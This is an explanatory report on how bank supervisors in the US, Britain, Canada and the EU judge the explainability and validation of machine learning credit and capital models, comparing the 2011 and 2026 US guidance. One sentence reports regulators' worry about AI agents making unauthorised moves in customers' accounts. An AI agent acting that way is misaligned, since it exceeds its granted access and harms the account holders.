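# What financial supervisors demand of machine learning explanations, and what carries over to frontier AI

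## How supervisors oversee models and what they mean by an explanation

A financial supervisor is a public authority that examines licensed financial firms and can order them to change what they do, but it does not run banks or pick their borrowers. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share this work for banks. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises British ones, and FINMA supervises Swiss ones. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) describes what supervisors want as assurance that firms understand the risks they are taking and have the governance and controls to manage them.

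Banks now assess many of those risks with models, which turn input data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying. They use models to price loans, detect fraud and work out how much capital they need to absorb losses. In machine learning, software derives the link between inputs and outputs from past cases. The resulting models often predict better than older methods but are harder to follow, so supervisors have had to decide when a bank may rely on a model that few people can understand. A similar decision now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

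### Law, binding rules and guidance

A law comes from a legislature and binds everyone it covers. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which treats the assessment of borrowers as a high-risk use of AI. Authorities also write binding rules under powers that laws give them. The rules on capital matter most for models. A bank may calculate its required capital with its own credit risk model, called an internal ratings-based (IRB) model, only if the supervisor permits it and the bank keeps to the conditions. Guidance, which ranks below both laws and binding rules, sets out what a supervisor regards as good practice. A bank that departs from it has not broken the law for that reason alone.

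Guidance on managing models is firmer in Britain than in the United States. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the three US agencies issued together in April 2026, promises that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to comply. They can still act against violations of law, or unsafe practices, that stem from poor management of models. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) "expects" every bank with permission to use its own capital models to meet a list of principles, and to assess itself against them at least once a year. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), a set of minor amendments, spells out that meeting the principles is not a condition for obtaining the permission, so a British bank can hold a valid permission for a model while its general management of models falls short.

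Few financial authorities have written regulations specifically for AI. Crisanto and colleagues say this is because existing rules already cover most of the risks and authorities generally prefer rules that apply regardless of the technology.

### What a bad model can do

Model risk is the chance of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Misuse deserves as much attention as error, because a model that is accurate for salaried borrowers can cause harm if a bank uses it for the self-employed.

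A flawed model most obviously harms the bank itself. If the model underestimates defaults in a fast-growing group of borrowers, the bank lends to them too cheaply and discovers the losses a year or two later. If the bank also uses that estimate to calculate its capital, it will hold too little to absorb those losses. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports a warning from insurance supervisors that such underpricing may go unnoticed in a model nobody can explain. A model can also harm customers by picking up a stand-in for ethnicity or sex and refusing people unlawfully, without the applicant or the bank knowing.

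The financial system is harmed only when many banks go wrong together. Banks that buy the same data or model may misjudge the same borrowers at the same time, and losses that one bank could absorb then fall on many. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, lists model risk among the ways AI could threaten stability.

Supervisors had this worry long before the current wave of AI. In 2001, the Basel Committee, which writes international bank standards, was preparing to let banks use their own credit ratings to calculate capital requirements. It warned that no one could be confident in the results of a "black box" that bank staff did not understand well. The later Basel III reforms removed the most advanced modelling options for some types of risk and set minimum values for both model inputs and outputs.

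### The life of a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank wants a machine learning model to score personal loan applications. *Guideline E-23*, which Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply from May 2027, gives the clearest account of the stages such a model goes through and who acts at each one. British and American supervisors describe much the same process.

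The head of consumer lending, as the model's owner, starts by writing down its purpose. The score will estimate the chance that an applicant falls three months behind on payments within a year. The bank will accept low-risk applicants automatically, refuse high-risk ones and pass the rest to a loan officer. OSFI wants owners of machine learning models to consider at this point how explainable the model must be, whether it needs additional controls and whether it could produce biased results. The bank also assigns a provisional risk rating. A large part of that rating is materiality, or how much depends on the model, given its purpose and the size of the decisions it affects. A score used to decide thousands of loans a month will get closer scrutiny than one used to sort marketing letters.

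Next the developers gather data on past loans. The records should be accurate, current, lawful to use, traceable to their source and representative of the people whom the bank will score. Representative data are hard to get because the bank will score all applicants but knows how loans turned out only for those it accepted. The developers then build several candidate models, which might include a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results, and an ensemble of several hundred small decision trees. They test each candidate on loans that were not used to build it, preferably including loans from a later period, and document their choices. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's standard, an outside expert should be able to understand from this record how the model operates and reproduce the results.

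Validators (OSFI calls them reviewers) then check whether the model works as intended and where it fails. They take no part in building it, so that they can judge it objectively. They examine its conceptual soundness, which is whether its design, assumptions and data choices make sense for its purpose. They also compare its predictions with what borrowers later did, which is called outcomes analysis. If they find, for example, that people who apply late at night get worse scores, the developers have to show why the time of application should be related to repayment, or remove it from the model. Validators can insist on this only if they have expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to force a change. US supervisors call this combination effective challenge.

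An approver, usually a committee or a senior manager, reads the validators' findings, confirms the risk rating and decides whether to go ahead. The approver may accept known weaknesses if other controls make up for them, such as using the score only for existing customers at first. Technology staff then install the model and check that it behaves in the live system as it did in testing.

Loan officers now use the model and are responsible for keeping to its intended purpose and remembering its limits. A branch that starts scoring small businesses with it is using it outside the scope the committee approved. The model's owner monitors whether defaults match the predictions, whether today's applicants still resemble those in the data, and how often officers override the score. The bank decides in advance how large a deviation will trigger a new review and what it will do if the model fails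 outright.

A new input, a new data supplier or a round of retraining can each count as a material change, and the model then goes back to the validators. Models that keep learning from new data fit this scheme poorly because they change constantly. OSFI lets each institution set its own criteria for when such a model has become materially different. When the score is retired, the owner warns everyone who relies on it, checks for effects on other systems that used it as an input, and keeps the old model for a time as a benchmark or fallback.

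Throughout these stages, the bank keeps an inventory of its models that records who is responsible for each one, its approved uses, its known limitations and its next review date. Internal auditors check that the whole process works but do not normally repeat the validation.

### Two words that trade places

Explanation comes up at almost every stage of a model's life, but the vocabulary is confusing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a person, and interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings. If a model recommends refusing a loan, explainability concerns why it recommended refusal, and interpretability concerns how it reached that recommendation. On these definitions, an interpretable model is always explainable, but the reverse does not hold, because someone may be able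 to describe the behaviour of a model whose workings nobody can trace. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor may conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent" and then has to judge whether that is enough for the model's particular use.

Other bodies define the terms differently. *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses explainability to mean how a system made a decision, and interpretability to mean why it did so and what the decision means to the user. NIST is revising the framework, and the definitions may change. The Prudential Regulation Authority also nearly reverses the BIS definitions. It ties interpretability to the cause of a decision, and explainability to whether people can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms.

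Authorities that use the word "explainability" disagree about who has to understand what. US financial regulators defined it in 2021 as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asks that people affected by a decision receive easy-to-understand information about how the system reached it. Engineers could meet the US definition by documenting every step by which several hundred trees turn an application into a score, but this wouldn't help a refused applicant. A short letter citing the applicant's existing debts might satisfy the OECD, but it would tell the PRA very little about the model's workings, which are what interest it. A supervisor therefore learns little from a bank's report that its model is "explainable" unless the bank also says which definition it used.

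### Models that people can read, and models that need explaining afterwards

Some models are simple enough to read. A small decision tree is a set of if-then rules that a loan officer can follow. A generalised additive model computes a separate contribution from each input and adds them together, so a reader can plot each one. These models quickly become harder to read as they grow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can hold only about seven rules in mind, and a large tree can have hundreds of branches.

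For more complex models, analysts use post hoc techniques, which examine a model's behaviour after it has produced its outputs. Some of these techniques explain how the model behaves across all cases (global explanations), and others explain which inputs led to a single output (local explanations). The two can differ sharply. For example, a global explanation of a credit score may give recent bankruptcy little weight because so few applicants have been bankrupt, even though it may decide the score of those who have.

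Five tools come up again and again:

- SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the gap between one prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many small alterations to one case, records the model's responses and fits a simple model to them, whose weights show which inputs mattered nearby.
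- A partial dependence plot traces how the model's average prediction moves as an analyst varies one input and leaves the others as they are in the data.
- Permutation importance measures how much accuracy the model loses when an analyst shuffles one input at random among the cases.
- A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision.

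SHAP and LIME are the best-known forms of feature attribution, methods that divide credit for a model's output among its inputs. Both explain a single case, though analysts often average SHAP values over many cases to describe the model's overall behavior. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) lists SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots as common practice at banks, but cautions that they can mislead about which inputs matter.

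### Who wants an explanation, and what for

People ask for explanations in order to do something with them, and what they want to do varies with their role.

| Who asks | What they need to know | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves overall, and why it gets particular cases wrong | Repair faults, drop misleading inputs, choose between candidates |
| Validator | Whether the design makes sense, and where it breaks down | Recommend approval, demand changes or propose limits on use |
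| Board | What the most important models can and cannot do, and what failure would cost | Decide how much model risk to accept, and question the results |
| Supervisor | Why the bank trusts the model, and on what evidence | Judge whether the bank understands its risks, and order changes if it does not |
| Customer | Why the bank made this one decision | Correct an error, contest the outcome or apply again on better terms |

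Developers, validators and supervisors mostly need global explanations, whereas a customer wants a local one and rarely has any use for technical detail. For customers, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a counterfactual, such as telling a mortgage applicant that they would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. The applicant can act on this, but it is of little use to a validator because it doesn't show whether the model treats debt sensibly for anyone else. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences.

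When the model is a credit score, each of these people is asking about a system with one purpose, a fixed list of inputs and a result that the bank can check against repayments within a few years. A frontier AI model takes open-ended requests for many purposes and can answer the same request differently each time, and its evaluators often have no agreed right answer to check against.

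## United States: validation, effective challenge and the 2026 guidance

From 2011 until April 2026, US bank supervisors judged models mainly against the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve wrote jointly with the OCC. Their earlier advice had concentrated on validation. SR 11-7 also covered the rest of a model's life, from the choice of data to the authority to restrict a model's use. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 crisis, before which banks had relied, with too little independent challenge, on models that underestimated how far losses would move together under stress.

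On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies kept most of the principles but removed much of the detail on how to carry them out.

### What changed

The table draws on both texts and on a comparison of them by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

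| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in scope | All banks under the Federal Reserve and the OCC, in proportion to their size and use of models. The FDIC joined in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, plus smaller ones with significant exposure to model risk |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates | Only a "complex" method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them do not count |
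| Frequency of validation | A review of every model at least once a year, and preferably a full validation at some fixed interval | No set interval. Timing depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes |
| Independence of validators | In general, people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the verdict. Pay can reward critical reviews | Enough independence to stay objective. The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
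| Role of the board | Sets the bank-wide approach with senior management, approves policies, reviews them yearly and keeps model risk within its tolerance | No specific duties, only a general call for clear roles and accountability |
| Legal force | Guidance, but with repeated references to "supervisory expectations" | Guidance, with an explicit statement that it sets no enforceable standards |

The narrower definition excludes many spreadsheets, as well as software that only applies fixed rules, such as refusing anyone below a minimum age. The agencies still apply their principles to any AI model that is neither generative nor agentic, so a machine learning system that computes credit scores from several hundred decision trees still counts as a model.

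Dropping the annual review is a smaller change than it sounds, because under the 2011 text the yearly review could simply confirm earlier validation work. The OCC (2025) had already told community banks that they did not have to validate models every year, and that it would not criticise them solely for how often they did so if their choice was reasonable. Large banks now have similar latitude.

Legal force is harder to determine, because SR 11-7 was formally non-binding too. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated it as law. American Banker reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, classed it as a rule under the law that lets Congress review agency rules. In the 2026 text, the agencies rule out reading the guidance as binding by promising not to criticise non-compliance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency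 Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) limits that promise to non-compliance "alone". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on unlawful or unsafe practices.

Suppose a large bank stops validating its mortgage score. An examiner can no longer criticise the bank just because the guidance describes validation as sound practice, but has to show that lending on an unchecked score is itself unsafe or has led the bank to break a law, for instance by discriminating against some applicants. This is easiest to show after losses or complaints have arrived, though the system is meant to catch errors before then.

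The footnote's effect therefore depends on what counts as unsafe. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a joint final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal findings supervisors use to tell a bank to fix something. The OCC said it aimed to focus supervisors on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticize banks, because the policies could obstruct the oversight needed for AI-related risks.

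### Conceptual soundness, and where interpretability comes in

To assess conceptual soundness, validators judge whether a model deserves trust before they know how its predictions turn out. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC wanted them to check the choice of variables, the key assumptions, and whether the data represented the bank's own customers. Developers had to support a model's theory with published research and sound industry practice, and compare the model with alternatives.

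Validators do part of this work through experiments that don't require them to read the model's inner workings. In a sensitivity analysis, they change an input slightly and check whether the output moves by a plausible amount. If an extra $50 of monthly income raises an applicant's predicted chance of default from 2% to 9%, the model is probably unstable. Changing several inputs together can expose unintended interactions, and testing extreme values shows where the model stops being reliable.

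The demand for theory is harder to meet. A logistic regression for credit risk has a rationale that an economist can argue with. People with more debt relative to income are less able to absorb a shock, so a higher debt-to-income ratio should raise the predicted probability of default. But nobody has a theory of why tree number 212 in an ensemble splits applicants at 31 months in their current job, because the software chose that split to improve the fit.

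The 2026 guidance allows for such models in its only mention of interpretability. The agencies say that evaluating theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. They do not define interpretability measures. A bank might reasonably offer a small model that people can read, or a feature attribution such as SHAP, although under the BIS definitions SHAP is a form of explainability rather than interpretability.

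The bank's other option is benchmarking, which means running a second model on the same cases and investigating the differences. For example, it could compare the ensemble with a logistic regression or a credit bureau's score. If the two mostly agree, there is some evidence for the ensemble. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC rightly warned against taking too much comfort from a close match, since two models built from the same past loans can share the same mistake. A match also doesn't explain why either model gives the answers it does. Under the 2026 wording, a bank could therefore make a respectable case for a model's conceptual soundness even if nobody could explain the model.

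The OCC once gave explainability more prominence. Its August 2021 "Model Risk Management" booklet for examiners listed explainability among the factors to weigh in judging an AI model (OCC, 2021). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance, withdrew that booklet and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new guidance does not contain the word "explainability". The OCC still sees a problem, however. Its 2026 report on risks to banks, quoted in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, lists "lack of explainability" first among the challenges of more advanced AI. A separate body of law, which the 2026 guidance does not change, also requires lenders to tell refused applicants the reasons for the refusal.

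### Outcomes analysis: a worked back-test

Back-testing is the strictest form of outcomes analysis. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC defined it as comparing a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period not used to build the model, measured over the same length of time as the forecast. A bank must therefore wait a year to back-test a model that predicts default within a year. In the meantime it can watch early signs such as first missed payments, but these do not replace back-testing.

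If a model assigns a 2% chance of default to 10,000 loans, the expected number of defaults is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. If borrowers default independently of one another, the variance is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 196 and the standard deviation is √196 = 14. The standard deviation is very slightly lower if 2% is an average over safer and riskier borrowers. With a correct model, the number of defaults would fall between roughly 173 and 227 in about 95 years out of 100.

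Now suppose 240 borrowers default. That is 40 more than expected, or 2.9 standard deviations. If the model were correct, so many defaults would occur only about three times in a thousand, so the validators would conclude that it is almost certainly too optimistic. They could also estimate by how much, because 240 defaults would fit reasonably well with a true default rate anywhere between about 2.1% and 2.7%.

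They would then look for the cause. The model may lack an important factor or treat a curved relationship as a straight line. If the excess is spread evenly and the model still ranks borrowers in the right order, the bank can scale all the predictions up by a fifth. If most of the extra defaults come from self-employed borrowers, scaling every prediction up would overcharge salaried borrowers and still undercharge the self-employed, so the developers have to rebuild the model.

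All of this rests on independence, which real borrowers do not have. When a large employer closes or interest rates jump, many of them get into trouble together. Let ρ be the correlation between the defaults of any two borrowers. The variance then becomes

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of loans and p the chance of default. Even a tiny correlation matters, because the formula multiplies it by nearly 10,000:

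| Correlation between two borrowers | Standard deviation of defaults | How far 240 lies above 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 2.9 standard deviations |
| 0.001 | 46 | 0.9 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 141 | 0.3 standard deviations |

With a correlation of 0.001 between loan defaults, a correct model would produce 240 or more defaults in roughly one year out of five. Validators who saw that many defaults could no longer tell whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad. Their data would be about as informative as data on 900 independent loans.

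More loans from the same year would hardly help. Because all of them went through the same economy, at that correlation the standard deviation of the default rate never falls below about 0.44 percentage points, however many loans the bank adds. Data from more years would help. If defaults averaged 240 a year over ten independent years, the excess would again stand out, at 2.7 standard deviations. But recessions can last longer than a year, so the years may not be independent, and a new model has no ten-year record. The bank can run the model on old loans, but the further back it goes, the less those borrowers resemble today's.

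Correlation between defaults can also hide a bad model. If a model predicts a 2% default rate and 2% of loans default during a boom, the match is weak evidence for the model when the rate over a full economic cycle is 3%. The 2011 guidance therefore treats validation as an important check in good times, when loss estimates tend to become too optimistic.

A back-test needs only predictions and results, so it works equally well on a model that nobody understands and is the natural check on an opaque one. However, it cannot show how a model will perform in conditions that have not yet occurred. For those, a bank has to rely on its assessment of conceptual soundness.

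### Monitoring

Under the 2026 guidance, a bank should check between back-tests whether a model still performs as expected after changes in products, customers, data or markets. The bank can decide how often to check. If performance has slipped, it can apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's output, or redevelop the model.

The 2011 guidance was more specific. The agencies expected banks to verify that incoming data remained accurate and that only authorised staff could alter the code, with every change logged. They also expected banks to study why staff overrode the model and how those cases turned out. Suppose loan officers approve 300 applicants whom the model would have refused, and these borrowers repay as well as everyone else. The officers evidently know something that the model does not use. The agencies took a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently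 improved results, as a sign that the model needed revision. Overrides are especially useful evidence about an opaque model, because an experienced officer can spot a wrong answer without knowing how the model reached it.

### Effective challenge

A bank can run all these tests and then ignore the results. The agencies address this problem with effective challenge, which concerns the people around the model more than the model itself. In 2011 they said it depended on incentives, competence and influence, which is much the same as the 2026 formula of expertise, independence and standing.

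The 2011 and 2026 guidance differ in how much they tell a bank about achieving effective challenge. The 2011 guidance explains why a bank should not leave criticism to the people who use a model. Lending managers tend to question a score that loses them business and accept one that makes their results look good, so their complaints expose only some of the errors. Validators therefore needed explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate unresolved problems. The agencies also suggested a test that requires no statistics. Examiners could check whether the bank had a record of cases in which validation had changed a model or its use, since a lack of such cases may mean that the validators have no influence.

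The 2026 guidance contains no such test. Under it, an urgent business need may also justify using a model before validation is complete, provided the bank informs the relevant people of the model's limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on its use. The 2011 text also allowed early use, but the reasons it gave were practical obstacles such as a shortage of data. Business urgency is a looser justification, and effective challenge is supposed to withstand commercial pressure.

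### Generative and agentic AI

Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI takes actions towards a goal. The agencies excluded both from the 2026 guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Because the exclusion depends on the type of technology, the guidance may cover only part of the process behind a single decision. If a bank uses a language model to extract an applicant's income from payslips and feeds the figure into a machine learning score, the guidance covers the score but not the language model, although an error in either could lead to the same wrongful refusal. Banks often buy such systems from suppliers, and the agencies ask them to validate the purchased models that the guidance covers.

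The agencies still expect banks to use their ordinary risk management to determine the controls on any tool the guidance excludes. Examiners began asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites a June Reuters report.

In April the agencies also promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information, which is a public call for comments that often comes before new guidance. It was to cover model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies had apparently not issued it by early December 2026. In a 2021 request, the FDIC and four other agencies asked how financial firms used AI, how they governed and controlled it, and what difficulties they met. The FDIC also published a request in November 2026, but about its examinations of banks' information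 technology. *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* (Bracken, 2026) links that request to worries about AI agents making unauthorised moves in customers' accounts.

Meanwhile, the OCC (2026) acted on its own in November 2026, giving its examiners a framework for what it calls "super intelligence", a new label for the technologies that US law defines as artificial intelligence. The framework is mostly relevant to generative and agentic systems. It suggests grading each use by the consequences of failure, the amount of agency the bank has handed over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Under the April guidance, such an agent might not count as a model.

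Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors that a bank may consider when it grades a use, along with reversibility, data sensitivity and several others. The framework also treats some model risk principles as instructive for these systems, with adjustments for models that change often or give different answers to the same question. Almost every suggestion is qualified with "may" or "could". The law firm notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, so it gives examiners questions to ask but no standard for judging a bank's answers.

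State authorities supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Most US banks are far below the $30 billion mark, so the state playbook may matter more than SR 26-2 for many of them.

### The case for lighter guidance, and the case against

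Supporters of the change argue that it spares banks unnecessary work. If examiners apply a guidance document as law, a bank has to spend validators' time on trivial spreadsheets as well as on models whose failure could bankrupt it. The OCC (2026) listed reducing unnecessary burden among its aims. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, had argued six months earlier that clearer guidance would lower the barriers to adopting AI. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that SR 11-7 addressed the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. For example, a bank that keeps a crude old credit score because approving a better one takes two years will misjudge more borrowers in the meantime.

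This argument is strong for trivial models and for annual reviews that only confirm the previous one, but weaker against SR 11-7 as a whole. The Consumer Bankers Association itself called the old guidance an effective foundation for managing model risk, even for banks adopting AI, and asked for clarification. The agencies could have addressed much of the complaint about burden with the new materiality test alone, while keeping firm expectations for the most important models.

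Critics focus on what the agencies left out. American Banker accepts that rigid use of SR 11-7 on language models was slowing careful adoption, but objects to removing the framework without replacing it. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work in sequence, each one's output becomes the next one's input, and a mistake can spread before anyone is clearly responsible for it. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general are pressing Congress on the same gap. They want it to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance.

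Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, replies that examiners have tools they can use now. The guidance offers some support for that. In both the 2011 and the 2026 versions, regulators ask banks to assess risk across models as well as one at a time, including how models depend on each other, which is much of what is needed to assess a chain of agents. Examiners can already apply this idea to agents, but a bank that declines to do so is not departing from any guidance, and the examiner must again prove that the practice is unsafe.

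## European Union: machine learning in models that set bank capital

Before a European bank uses a model to set its capital, it must convince its supervisor that the model meets the conditions in the Capital Requirements Regulation, an EU law that binds banks directly. In the United States, by contrast, an examiner who objects to a bank's model must now show that using it is unsafe or unlawful. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest euro-area banks. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common standards for bank supervisors across the EU, has advised on how machine learning could meet the Regulation's conditions.

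### How an estimate becomes capital

An IRB model usually works in two steps. In risk differentiation, the bank ranks borrowers and sorts them into grades. In risk quantification, it estimates how often borrowers in each grade default over the long run. A formula in the regulation then turns the estimates into capital. For mortgages, the capital required for each euro lent is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √0.15 × G(0.999)) / √0.85) − PD]

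where PD is the probability of default within a year, LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses after a default, N is the standard normal distribution function and G is its inverse. The formula assumes a correlation of 0.15 between borrowers and works out the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. It subtracts PD because the bank should already cover an average year's losses through its pricing and provisions.

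Take €10 billion of mortgages on which the bank loses 20% of the loan after a default:

| Estimated probability of default | Minimum capital |
|---|---|
| 1% | €201 million |
| 1.5% | €261 million |
| 2% | €313 million |
| 3% | €398 million |

If a new model lowers the estimated probability of default from 2% to 1.5%, the bank needs €52 million less capital. A model can also lower the capital requirement without predicting fewer defaults. Suppose it splits the same borrowers into two halves, one at 1% and the other at 3%. The average is still 2%, but the requirement falls to about €299 million, because required capital rises less than proportionally with risk. If the split reflects only chance patterns in old data, the bank has too little capital.

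Supervisors are stricter about machine learning in capital models than in any other use because a bank that underestimates risk in its capital model profits from the mistake until the losses arrive, and part of the cost may then fall on creditors or taxpayers. The sums are also large. According to the ECB (2025), the banks it supervises used internal models to calculate about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposure in June 2024. Credit accounted for about 83% of their total risk-weighted exposure, so these models determined roughly half of the total.

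When a bank applies for permission to use a model, the Central Bank of Ireland (2022) asks for the documents on how the bank developed, validated and audited the model, a description of its controls and computer systems, a plan for introducing it, proof that the bank's own committees approved it, and a self-assessment against the regulation.

### What the regulation demands

A bank's estimates must be "plausible and intuitive" and rest on the factors that drive the risk. The inputs must form a reasonable and effective basis for the prediction. The bank must also record why it chose its rating criteria, in enough detail for an outsider to understand why a borrower was given a grade, repeat the assignment and judge whether it was appropriate. A page of weights is enough for a logistic regression, but with a model made of several hundred decision trees, an outsider could repeat the calculation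 without understanding why it produced that grade.

Human judgement must complement the model, both when the bank builds it and when staff apply it. Staff can override a rating, but the bank has to document each override. They can override ratings well only if they know what the model has already taken into account. An analyst who downgrades a company for losing its main customer counts the loss twice if the model has already lowered the rating because of the resulting fall in account turnover.

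The regulation also requires independent validation. The ECB expects it before a model is first used and every year after that, though the US agencies have dropped the annual interval. Large, complex banks should keep developers and validators in separate units under different senior managers, while small ones may use separate staff within one unit. A bank that uses machine learning extensively may need a stricter separation than it otherwise would.

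Finally, the bank has to use the model's ratings in its own credit approvals and risk management, a requirement supervisors call the use test. Without it, a bank could show the supervisor a model that understates risk and use a more realistic one for lending. If a bank leaves the machine learning part of its capital model out of its lending decisions, the ECB expects it to document the reason.

### Complexity must earn its place

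The EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) contains recommendations, first proposed in 2021, for meeting these duties. They cover models with many parameters that need large amounts of data and can capture non-linear relationships, so they do not cover ordinary regression. The EBA chose not to list the techniques it would accept.

The EBA's central recommendation is that banks avoid complexity unless it significantly improves prediction. A bank should not add inputs that carry little information, use free text where conventional data predict about as well, or choose an elaborate method when a simpler one gives similar results. The EBA does not say how large an improvement must be to count as significant.

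A bank should examine each input statistically and economically. Developers run a sensitivity analysis on the input, measure its overall weight, and then have to explain why the relationship makes economic sense. If borrowers who have lived longer at one address seem safer, the reason may be that stable housing goes with stable income. Varying one input at a time can miss interactions between inputs. If long residence lowers the risk for homeowners and raises it for tenants, the two effects may cancel out and make the input look irrelevant.

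The findings go into a plain summary of the main inputs and how they affect predictions, written for everyone who works with the model. Directors and senior managers also need a good understanding, but can get it from high-level documentation. Developers, validators and the staff who control credit risk need enough skill to assess the economic reasoning themselves. The EBA's outline for the summary leaves out cases where the model fails, so a director could read it carefully and still trust the model too much.

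Overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the data used to build it and then does worse on new cases, gets particular attention. Banks should therefore check whether a model performs worse on loans held back for testing than on the development data. Validators should also ask why developers chose particular hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as how many branches a tree may have.

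The EBA wants the model's parameters to stay generally stable, because credit risk is not supposed to change quickly. A break in the economy or in the bank's processes or data may justify an update. A model that tracks current conditions too closely would also make capital requirements fall in a boom and rise in a recession, when banks find it hardest to raise money.

### Thin evidence on what banks do

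The consultation behind these recommendations received 14 responses, eight from associations and the rest from individual financial institutions and advisory firms. Many described plans or brief experience, and the EBA advised caution in drawing conclusions.

The EBA nevertheless reported that 40% of respondents used Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, to explain their models. Another 28% named better reporting and documentation, 20% graphical tools and 8% sensitivity analysis. These figures cannot be shares of 14 respondents, since five would be 36% and six 43%. They fit 25 mentions, with ten for Shapley values, seven for documentation, five for graphs and two for sensitivity analysis, so the EBA probably counted answers rather than respondents. Either way, the figures reflect what a few respondents favoured. They don't measure whether Shapley values identify the right inputs,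 which Bank of England staff have tested.

The responses may also understate the use of machine learning. Only a few respondents mentioned its use in valuing collateral, but supervisors in several countries believed this use was more common and knew of projects that banks were already putting in place.

The EBA found that most banks used some form of regression in their capital models, and that fewer used decision trees, random forests (which combine the answers of many trees) or other machine learning. Neither the EBA nor the ECB names a bank with an approved machine learning model for credit risk capital, though some may well exist, since permissions need not be publicized. Respondents often described using machine learning to support another model. Developers used random forests and boosted trees to choose that model's inputs, and validators built challenger models to test the official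 one.

The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI. Machine learning is less common in the models that set bank capital, which the EBA attributed partly to doubts about whether it could satisfy the capital rules.

### The ECB's expectations

In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. Banks had asked for clarification, according to the ECB (2025), which discussed its plans with them at roundtables in late 2024. The only change the ECB (2026) lists in the current edition, from June 2026, is that it removed material on estimating how much of a credit line borrowers will draw before they default. The guide explains how the ECB interprets the law and cannot add legal duties.

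Like the EBA, the ECB expects banks to justify a model's complexity by its benefits, but it accepts more kinds of benefit. A bank may cite better prediction, more efficient decisions or better steering of risk. This is reasonable for a lending tool, but it could let a bank justify a complex capital model by the staff time it saves, even if the model predicts no better than a simpler one.

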